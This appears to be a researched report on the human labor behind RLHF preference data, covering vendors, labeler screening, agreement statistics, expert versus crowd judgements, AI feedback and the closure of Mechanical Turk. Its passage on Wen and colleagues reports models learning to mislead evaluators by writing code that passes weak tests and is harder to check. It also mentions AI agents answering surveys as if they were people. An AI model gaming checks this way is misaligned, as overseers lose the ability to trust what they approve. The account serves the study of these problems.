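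Anthropic was a Surge AI customer by 2022. In a case study on its website, Surge says that Anthropic had struggled to find skilled labelers and build quality controls, and that making labeling tools took time from its research. Surge also says that Anthropic tried several other platforms and could not get the quality it needed. The case study quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder, calling Surge "an excellent partner". Surge's explanation is plausible, given how much daily contact Anthropic's first labelers had needed, but the case study is advertising and includes no agreement rates from before or after the change.

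### Meta's 1.4 million comparisons

Meta's work on *Llama 2* (2023) shows why demand for preference data grew. Meta first bought example answers written by people. It found that 27,540 were enough, and that results improved when it replaced millions of examples from existing datasets with fewer from its own vendors. Researchers then examined 180 examples and found that the model's answers were often as good as the human ones. Paying people to write answers the model could match had little point, so Meta moved more of its effort to comparisons.

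Meta collected 1,418,091 preference comparisons for Llama 2, about 66 times as many as WebGPT. Even at one minute each, that is about 12 years of full-time work for one person. It gathered them in weekly batches, using recent versions of the model, because the reward model's scores became less reliable as the model improved and its answers became unlike those the reward model had learned from. This was a compromise between online collection and one large batch, which would have gone out of date. Weekly collection also required a large workforce to be available for months, which is hard to arrange through individual freelancers.

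Meta reported that different vendors and platforms could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance", and concluded that buyers needed to check even vendor-supplied data. This is among the most direct statements from a large laboratory that the choice of supplier matters. However, the finding concerned the example answers, not the comparisons. Meta did not publish the vendors' names or the size of the differences.

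Meta's own selection process had four tests:

- Candidates took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, and needed 90% on grammar to continue.
- They answered 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of them.
- They graded and ranked answers in 31 further questions, and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26.
- They wrote answers to at least six requests, which Meta's staff scored by hand.

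Even so, reward models trained on these labels could predict new ones only moderately well. On held-out comparisons of helpfulness, Meta's helpfulness model picked the labeler's choice 63.2% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Close comparisons explain most of the low figure. Labelers had also rated how much better their choice was, and the model was right on 80.7% of pairs with a "significantly better" answer but only 54.7% of pairs where the labeler was unsure or thought the difference negligible. Labelers also agreed with each other more often when the difference was large. A more careful workforce can do little to make choices between about equally good answers more predictable.

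Meta used the strength of preference in training by adding a margin, m, to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is larger when the labeler reported a clearer difference between the two answers. If the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. This gives more weight to the comparisons that labelers find easiest, but a labeler's mistake also does more harm when the labeler was confident.

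Meta kept a similar process for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new comparisons. Some comparisons also included an edited version of the preferred answer, which ranked above both originals. Meta still did some of the work that OpenAI's researchers had done in their chat room, analysing the quality of incoming data and sending annotators specific feedback.

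### Selecting people without buying finished data

DeepMind recruited raters from a public platform but screened them strictly. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that backs its answers with quotations from web pages. The researchers tested paid contractors "on a publicly available platform" and kept those who agreed with the researchers' own preferences on at least 85% of a set of test items. These "super raters" supplied all the training data, including 33,242 rated pairs of answers. The 85% was an entry requirement measured on chosen items, while WebGPT's 74% was an average over ordinary work, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

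DeepMind relied more on task design when training its dialogue agent Sparrow. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters completed an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks, and saw the web evidence beside each answer so they could check claims without doing their own research. Passing the checks showed that raters understood the instructions, but they still often lacked the knowledge or context to decide whether the evidence supported a statement.

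Researchers who used Prolific were often more interested in who was answering. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on the dataset, participants were recruited through Prolific. The UK and US samples had 300 people each and matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave, then talked to some of the 21 language models in the study and rated the replies.

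Prolific's pool can support much larger studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US to evaluate 28 models and paid them the platform's recommended rate of £9 an hour. It set quotas for 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

This approach partly answers the objection that a few dozen contractors were setting the standard for everyone. It also rules out selecting people by their agreement with researchers, because such studies are meant to measure differences in preference.

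### Two months of checking for BeaverTails

The best published measurements of a vendor's progress come from a smaller project, *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built at Peking University for training models to be both helpful and harmless. The researchers paid a labeling company, AIJet Data, more than the usual market price and never dealt with its workers directly. AIJet started with about 200 candidates and chose 70 who matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. These workers labeled full-time, eight hours a day.

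AIJet's checkers reviewed each batch first, and then the researchers sampled at least 10% of it. The researchers accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. Two researchers had to inspect a batch before the team could reject it.

For the first two weeks, AIJet's client rejected all the labels, although every worker had passed the test and AIJet had already checked their work. AIJet asked for urgent face-to-face meetings, and the two sides then discussed workers' questions almost daily. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

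Much of the improvement came from changing the task. Workers had been deciding whether an answer was safe and ranking it against others in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a harmless reply to a harmful question. Better workers would not have solved this, because the instructions were too vague. Ji and colleagues split the work in two. Workers first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation or self-harm, and then ranked the answers. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

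The final agreement rate is weaker evidence about the preference labels than it appears. In the larger of the two released datasets, workers agreed on 81.7% of safety labels, but on only 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. Corrected for chance, those rates are about 0.63, 0.25 and 0.22.

These figures are hard to reconcile with 90% agreement on everything. If two people each match the same answer key on 90% of two-way choices, they must agree with each other on at least 80%. Agreement on safety labels meets that minimum, but agreement on preferences is well below it. The 90% may therefore mostly reflect safety labels. Or, when reviewing rankings that workers had already made, the checkers may have accepted many that they would not have chosen themselves.

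If an acceptance threshold makes a company's payment depend on the checker's approval, its workers will also learn to give the answers the checker likes, which may not be the ones they think are better. Ji and colleagues saw this risk and did not demand 100% agreement, partly because no vendor could afford it and partly because it might add more of the research team's own biases. The rise in agreement to around 90% shows that the vendor learned the researchers' standard, but it doesn't show that the standard was right.

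### A market of a few large buyers

Contrary Research puts Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion and Scale's at $870 million. Surge had taken no outside investment and charged at least 50% more than its competitors, sometimes several times as much. Its sales depended on a few customers. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts with Scale amid doubts about its neutrality, and that Surge and another vendor, Mercor, gained business as a result.

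A labeling company sees its customers' instructions, which describe how they want their models to behave. It also sees the requests their models handle badly, and sometimes answers from unreleased models. A laboratory has good reason to keep this information from a company nearly half owned by a rival. Customers may therefore have left Scale even if they were happy with its labels, so the shift towards Surge in 2025 is weak evidence that Surge's data was better.

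Large contracts did not guarantee good data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes a recurring pattern of vendors failing to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Other vendors advertised customers they had never worked with and, when challenged, said they "didn't know how that happened". Lambert doesn't name the companies, so his account isn't evidence against Surge or Scale in particular.

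Even an honest contract involves a good deal of waste. In Lambert's example, a purchase worth about $500,000 runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks settling what the instructions mean, and the buyer expects to discard more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. The model should be visibly improving by the fourth or fifth week. If the buyer's training system isn't ready by then, the remaining deliveries are hard to postpone because vendors schedule their labelers weeks or months ahead. The buyer may then be paying for comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model, and regards this as a normal cost of doing business.

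## Workers' use of language models, demand for experts and the closure of Mechanical Turk, 2023 to 2026

While laboratories were signing contracts with vendors, workers on open marketplaces became able to finish writing tasks much faster by giving them to a chatbot. A client who pays for human judgement and receives a model's output could have generated that output itself, probably for less.

### How many workers used language models

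In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often Mechanical Turk workers used language models. Around June 1, 2023, they paid workers $1 per summary to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries from 44 people. They then trained a classifier on summaries written by people for a 2019 study and summaries written by ChatGPT. In tests, it told the two apart 99% of the time. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely.

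The workers' keystrokes supported the classifier's results. At the stricter threshold, it flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, and most of the summaries it flagged shared little text with the abstract. But the sample was small, and the 95% interval for the higher estimate ran from 31% to 61%. The researchers had also picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT.

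Preference comparisons are different because the labeler submits only a click. A chatbot saves no typing, though it can save reading, which is most of the work when the answers are long. It also leaves no text to inspect. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that works on clicks. The client has a language model answer the same questions and groups together those on which the model gave the same answer. Within each group, a worker's score is roughly

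(how often they match a colleague on the same question) − (how often their answer to one question matches a colleague's answer to another)

Suppose the model prefers answer A throughout a group of questions, and two careful workers each choose A 70% of the time. Their answers to unrelated questions would match 58% of the time, so if they match on 75% of shared questions, they score 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17. A worker who copies the model always chooses A, matches a careful colleague 70% of the time on both shared and unrelated questions, and scores zero. The method can catch people who copy or click at random on some questions, but may miss someone who reads the answers and then blends their own view with the model's. An ordinary agreement check would give copiers high scores, because workers who use the same model tend to agree.

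At first, vetted participants were not much less likely than the open crowd to use language models. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, whose team included Prolific staff, gave the summarization task to 168 people on Prolific in July 2023 and estimated that about a third used language models. In a second experiment, asking people directly not to use them and showing the abstract as an image cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The machine-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones, so a client checking only for quality would have preferred them.

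Two years later, in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants for either admitting they had used a language model or copying and pasting in ways that suggested it. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

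Flagged participants answered an easy multiple-choice question correctly 67.4% of the time, against 90.9% for everyone else, although every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Many of them had probably used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest without much thought. Carelessness may therefore have been a bigger problem than AI in preference data collected entirely through clicks.

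Newer AI agents can complete a whole survey by themselves. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for them on seven platforms, using five tests that only 2.4% of people tested in person failed. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific and 41% on a CloudResearch service that recruits from Mechanical Turk. These tests can miss people who only use a chatbot to improve their own answers. Bots may also be completing tasks that involve no writing. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, found bot-like reaction times in several of the 39 Prolific participants in an experiment.

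These studies explain why a client would avoid Mechanical Turk by 2025, but not why OpenAI avoided crowdsourcing sites in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. None of them measured the workforce of a specialist vendor such as Surge or Scale.

### Errors that labelers miss

The argument for hiring experts applies even if every labeler is honest. A labeler who can't follow a proof or a treatment plan can still judge it on clarity, confidence and layout. Training then rewards those qualities, whether or not the answers are right.

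*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with programming problems. In a pilot, evaluators usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests. To imitate what such evaluators would approve, the researchers trained a model by rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct.

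After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the share that worked barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people normally look for. The same thing happened when 35 evaluators from Upwork had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. When the reward model was trained on public votes between chatbots, their error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.

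However, the students could program, so they were not laypeople. They had too little time to test the code thoroughly. The experiment is strong evidence that RLHF leads models to exploit weak checking, and a degree helps only if the labeler has the time and tools to check. WebGPT's contractors, who spent about ten minutes on each comparison and had the sources at hand, may have been better placed to judge answers than a hurried expert.

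### Do experts prefer different answers?

The most direct comparison uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) focuses on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In the other disagreements, one group called a tie. Disagreement between the groups is probably higher across all pairs, because the pairs that divided either group are harder.

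Both groups would have ranked the dataset's six models in the same order, but this is only mildly reassuring. Jha calculates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching groups would change at least one model's place 86% of the time. Reward models also learn from individual pairs, not rankings, and Jha did not train one to test how much the choice of group matters.

MultiPref's 9.2% gap need not come from errors by the crowd or from any knowledge it lacked, since two expert groups can evidently differ about as much as experts and a crowd do. Jha made the same calculation for MT-Bench, another set of comparisons, where the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts had judged the same answers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of pairs.

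The differences can be much larger in creative writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of 50 well-known authors by AI models and by graduates of creative writing programs. When the models worked from a prompt, 28 readers with the same training as the human writers chose the AI excerpt as better written about a quarter of the time, going by the study's odds ratios. The 516 college-educated readers from Prolific chose it about 57% of the time. A reward model trained on either group's choices would have learned to favour the writing that the other group liked less.

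After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups favored the AI excerpts, with the trained readers preferring them 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The groups had disagreed before that, when the trained readers marked down text with recognizable AI habits, such as clichés, which the general readers didn't seem to mind. Professional loyalty may also have influenced the trained readers, since they had written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own.

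There is less evidence on the reward models themselves. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA bought comparisons from the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Labelers needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software work experience to judge code, and NVIDIA banned them from using language models. Reward models trained on the results scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two standard tests, about ten points above the previous best. But the dataset was more than four times the size of its predecessor and had longer conversations and more varied requests, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the labelers' expertise.

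*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) describes recruiting experts through Surge AI at $250 an hour to judge answers in mathematics and 30 other subjects. Even these experts found it hard to agree until the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions.

### Why agreement is a weaker test when good answers differ

In MultiPref, the two experts who labelled the same pair of answers gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Frequent disagreement means that someone is making mistakes if the question has one right answer, but competent people can also disagree because both answers are good.

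People sometimes disagree with their own earlier preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeated 75 comparisons of personalized answers in a second session. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much" better, and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better.

A rough calculation shows how far this limits agreement between people. Treat each comparison as a choice between two answers, and suppose a person picks the one they really prefer with probability q, independently each time. Then

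q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8

Two people with identical tastes and the same unsteadiness would also agree only 68% of the time. If their real preferences differed on a share d of the pairs, they would agree

0.68(1 − d) + 0.32d

of the time, or about 61% when d is 20%. A vendor whose labelers agree 61% of the time could therefore have careful workers who want somewhat different things. It could equally have careless workers who want the same thing, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish them.

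High agreement can mislead too. The chance-corrected agreement score for Wang and colleagues' data is about 0.89, far higher than in the earlier projects. But this score counts near misses as partial agreement, and NVIDIA calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarding pairs that still divided labelers. Labelers with special qualifications judged the science and code questions, but the score for those was practically the same as for general questions, which didn't require such qualifications.

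### Feedback from AI models

If lay labelers miss errors and experts cost hundreds of dollars an hour, a developer might prefer to have a language model do the comparisons. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave a large model, PaLM 2, a request with two answers, asked it to reason about which was better, and recorded the probability it gave each. Because the model could favour an answer because of its position, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on those probabilities instead of human choices.

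Human evaluators then compared the finished systems with each other and with a baseline model trained on example answers without reinforcement learning. For summaries, they preferred the system trained on AI feedback to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the system trained on human feedback. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators preferred the two systems about equally often when comparing them directly. They rated 88% of the AI-feedback system's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback system and 64% for the baseline. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

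That is a good result for AI feedback on ordinary tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic had collected the human labels it matched for their summarization and assistant projects, and neither set came from specialists. People also judged the final outputs, so an error they found convincing could have counted in either system's favour.

Later work suggests that AI labels have replaced lay judgement more easily than expert judgement. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing models already often outperform non-expert raters, and only the best human labels can improve them further. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found models more reliable than its human annotators on mathematics and code, where the annotators were not always experts. Even so, AI labels matched a trusted set of human judgements best when people guided the model and it had access to relevant examples.

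In medicine the results are more mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites close agreement between AI judges and people on clinical summaries, but also a study of real cases in which ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. Models also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), this bias raised a model's own medical answers by between 0.3 and 2.9 places in a ranking, depending on the judging model.

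The choice of whom to hire as annotators can also affect AI judges. Jha tested three open-weight models on MultiPref, and all of them agreed with crowd workers more often than with experts, by four to seven percentage points. They also reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the answers. These models were small enough to run on a single workstation, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

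### What experts are now hired to do

For some subjects, developers no longer need anyone to compare answers. Wang and colleagues note that developers can train a model on mathematics or competitive programming by checking its answers automatically. Someone still has to write the problems and specify what counts as a correct answer. In occupations without an automatic check, a specialist may have to describe what the work involves before anyone can judge whether a model does it well.

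Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* uses internal documents and a contractor's account to describe one example, OpenAI's Project Stagecraft. The data-labeling company Handshake AI pays freelancers at least $50 an hour to write material about their own occupations, which range from farming to commercial flying. Each freelancer invents a persona and writes tasks that resemble real work. The project has employed about 3,000 to 4,000 people. According to Handshake's training guide, the data will help "map economically relevant tasks and evaluate the model's capabilities".

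A preference comparison records which of two existing answers one person preferred, and it loses value as models improve and their answers change. Laboratories can give a realistic task to each new model, and writing one requires knowing how a job is done, including what a client would ask for and which documents they would supply. High pay for writing these tasks shows that laboratories value occupational knowledge, but it doesn't show that experts' preference comparisons are worth the same premium.

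### Working conditions at the new suppliers

Higher pay has not always brought steady work. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) draws on interviews with four people who had worked for Uber's AI-training business, three of them on Google projects. All said Uber paid more per hour than similar jobs they had held, but they described chaotic scheduling and little training, and some contractors received no hours in a given week. Uber dismissed one contractor by email about a week after they started, without giving a reason. It recruited another at $150 an hour but never gave him any work. Uber and Google did not respond to Business Insider's requests for comment.

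AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Scale AI's platform Outlier and its competitors. One British worker earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work but nothing for 12 hours of training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour. Others reported long waits for tasks, and a worker in India said Outlier suspended their account without paying what it owed. Former contractors have sued Scale in California, alleging unpaid wages and misclassification. Outlier declined to answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions, but its general manager said the platform offers flexible extra income and had paid contributors hundreds of millions of dollars in a year.

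These are allegations from people who chose to talk to reporters, so they can't show how common the problems are. Some Outlier workers said their pay fell once they exceeded the time allowed for a task, and that they earned nothing if they ran out of overtime. Paying this way gives labelers a reason to rush, which could affect the quality of the data. OpenAI had tried to remove that incentive in 2020 by paying its labelers by the hour.

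### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026. News broke on August 25 that it would close the site, and the site closed on September 30. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) add that customers of two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, can no longer send labeling or review work to Mechanical Turk's workers.

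Amazon said in its notice only that it had made the decision "following an assessment". Krista Pawloski, an organizer with the workers' group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the site had been in decline for years as Amazon invested less in it and workers moved to competitors. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) both cite the rise of Scale, Mercor and Prolific and workers' use of AI as reasons.

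Both explanations are plausible, but Amazon has confirmed neither. The two articles also repeat the claim that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI, which generalizes to the whole site an upper estimate based on 46 summaries in 2023. The laboratories' departure is unlikely to fully explain the closure either, since Mechanical Turk had many other customers. According to Pawloski, some insurance and travel companies still depended on it when the closure was announced.

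*Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) focuses on who takes responsibility for the workers. Krystal Kauffman turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015 after a serious illness, relied on it as a full-time job, and later became an organizer with Turkopticon. Kauffman writes that only some users saw the closure notice and that most workers heard the news from one another. Amazon emailed them two days later, leaving them about a month to replace the income. Kauffman rejects the defence that people freely chose low-paid work, since many were carers or had disabilities that ruled out ordinary jobs. Kauffman also argues that AI companies still need this labor, while the law gives workers few protections.
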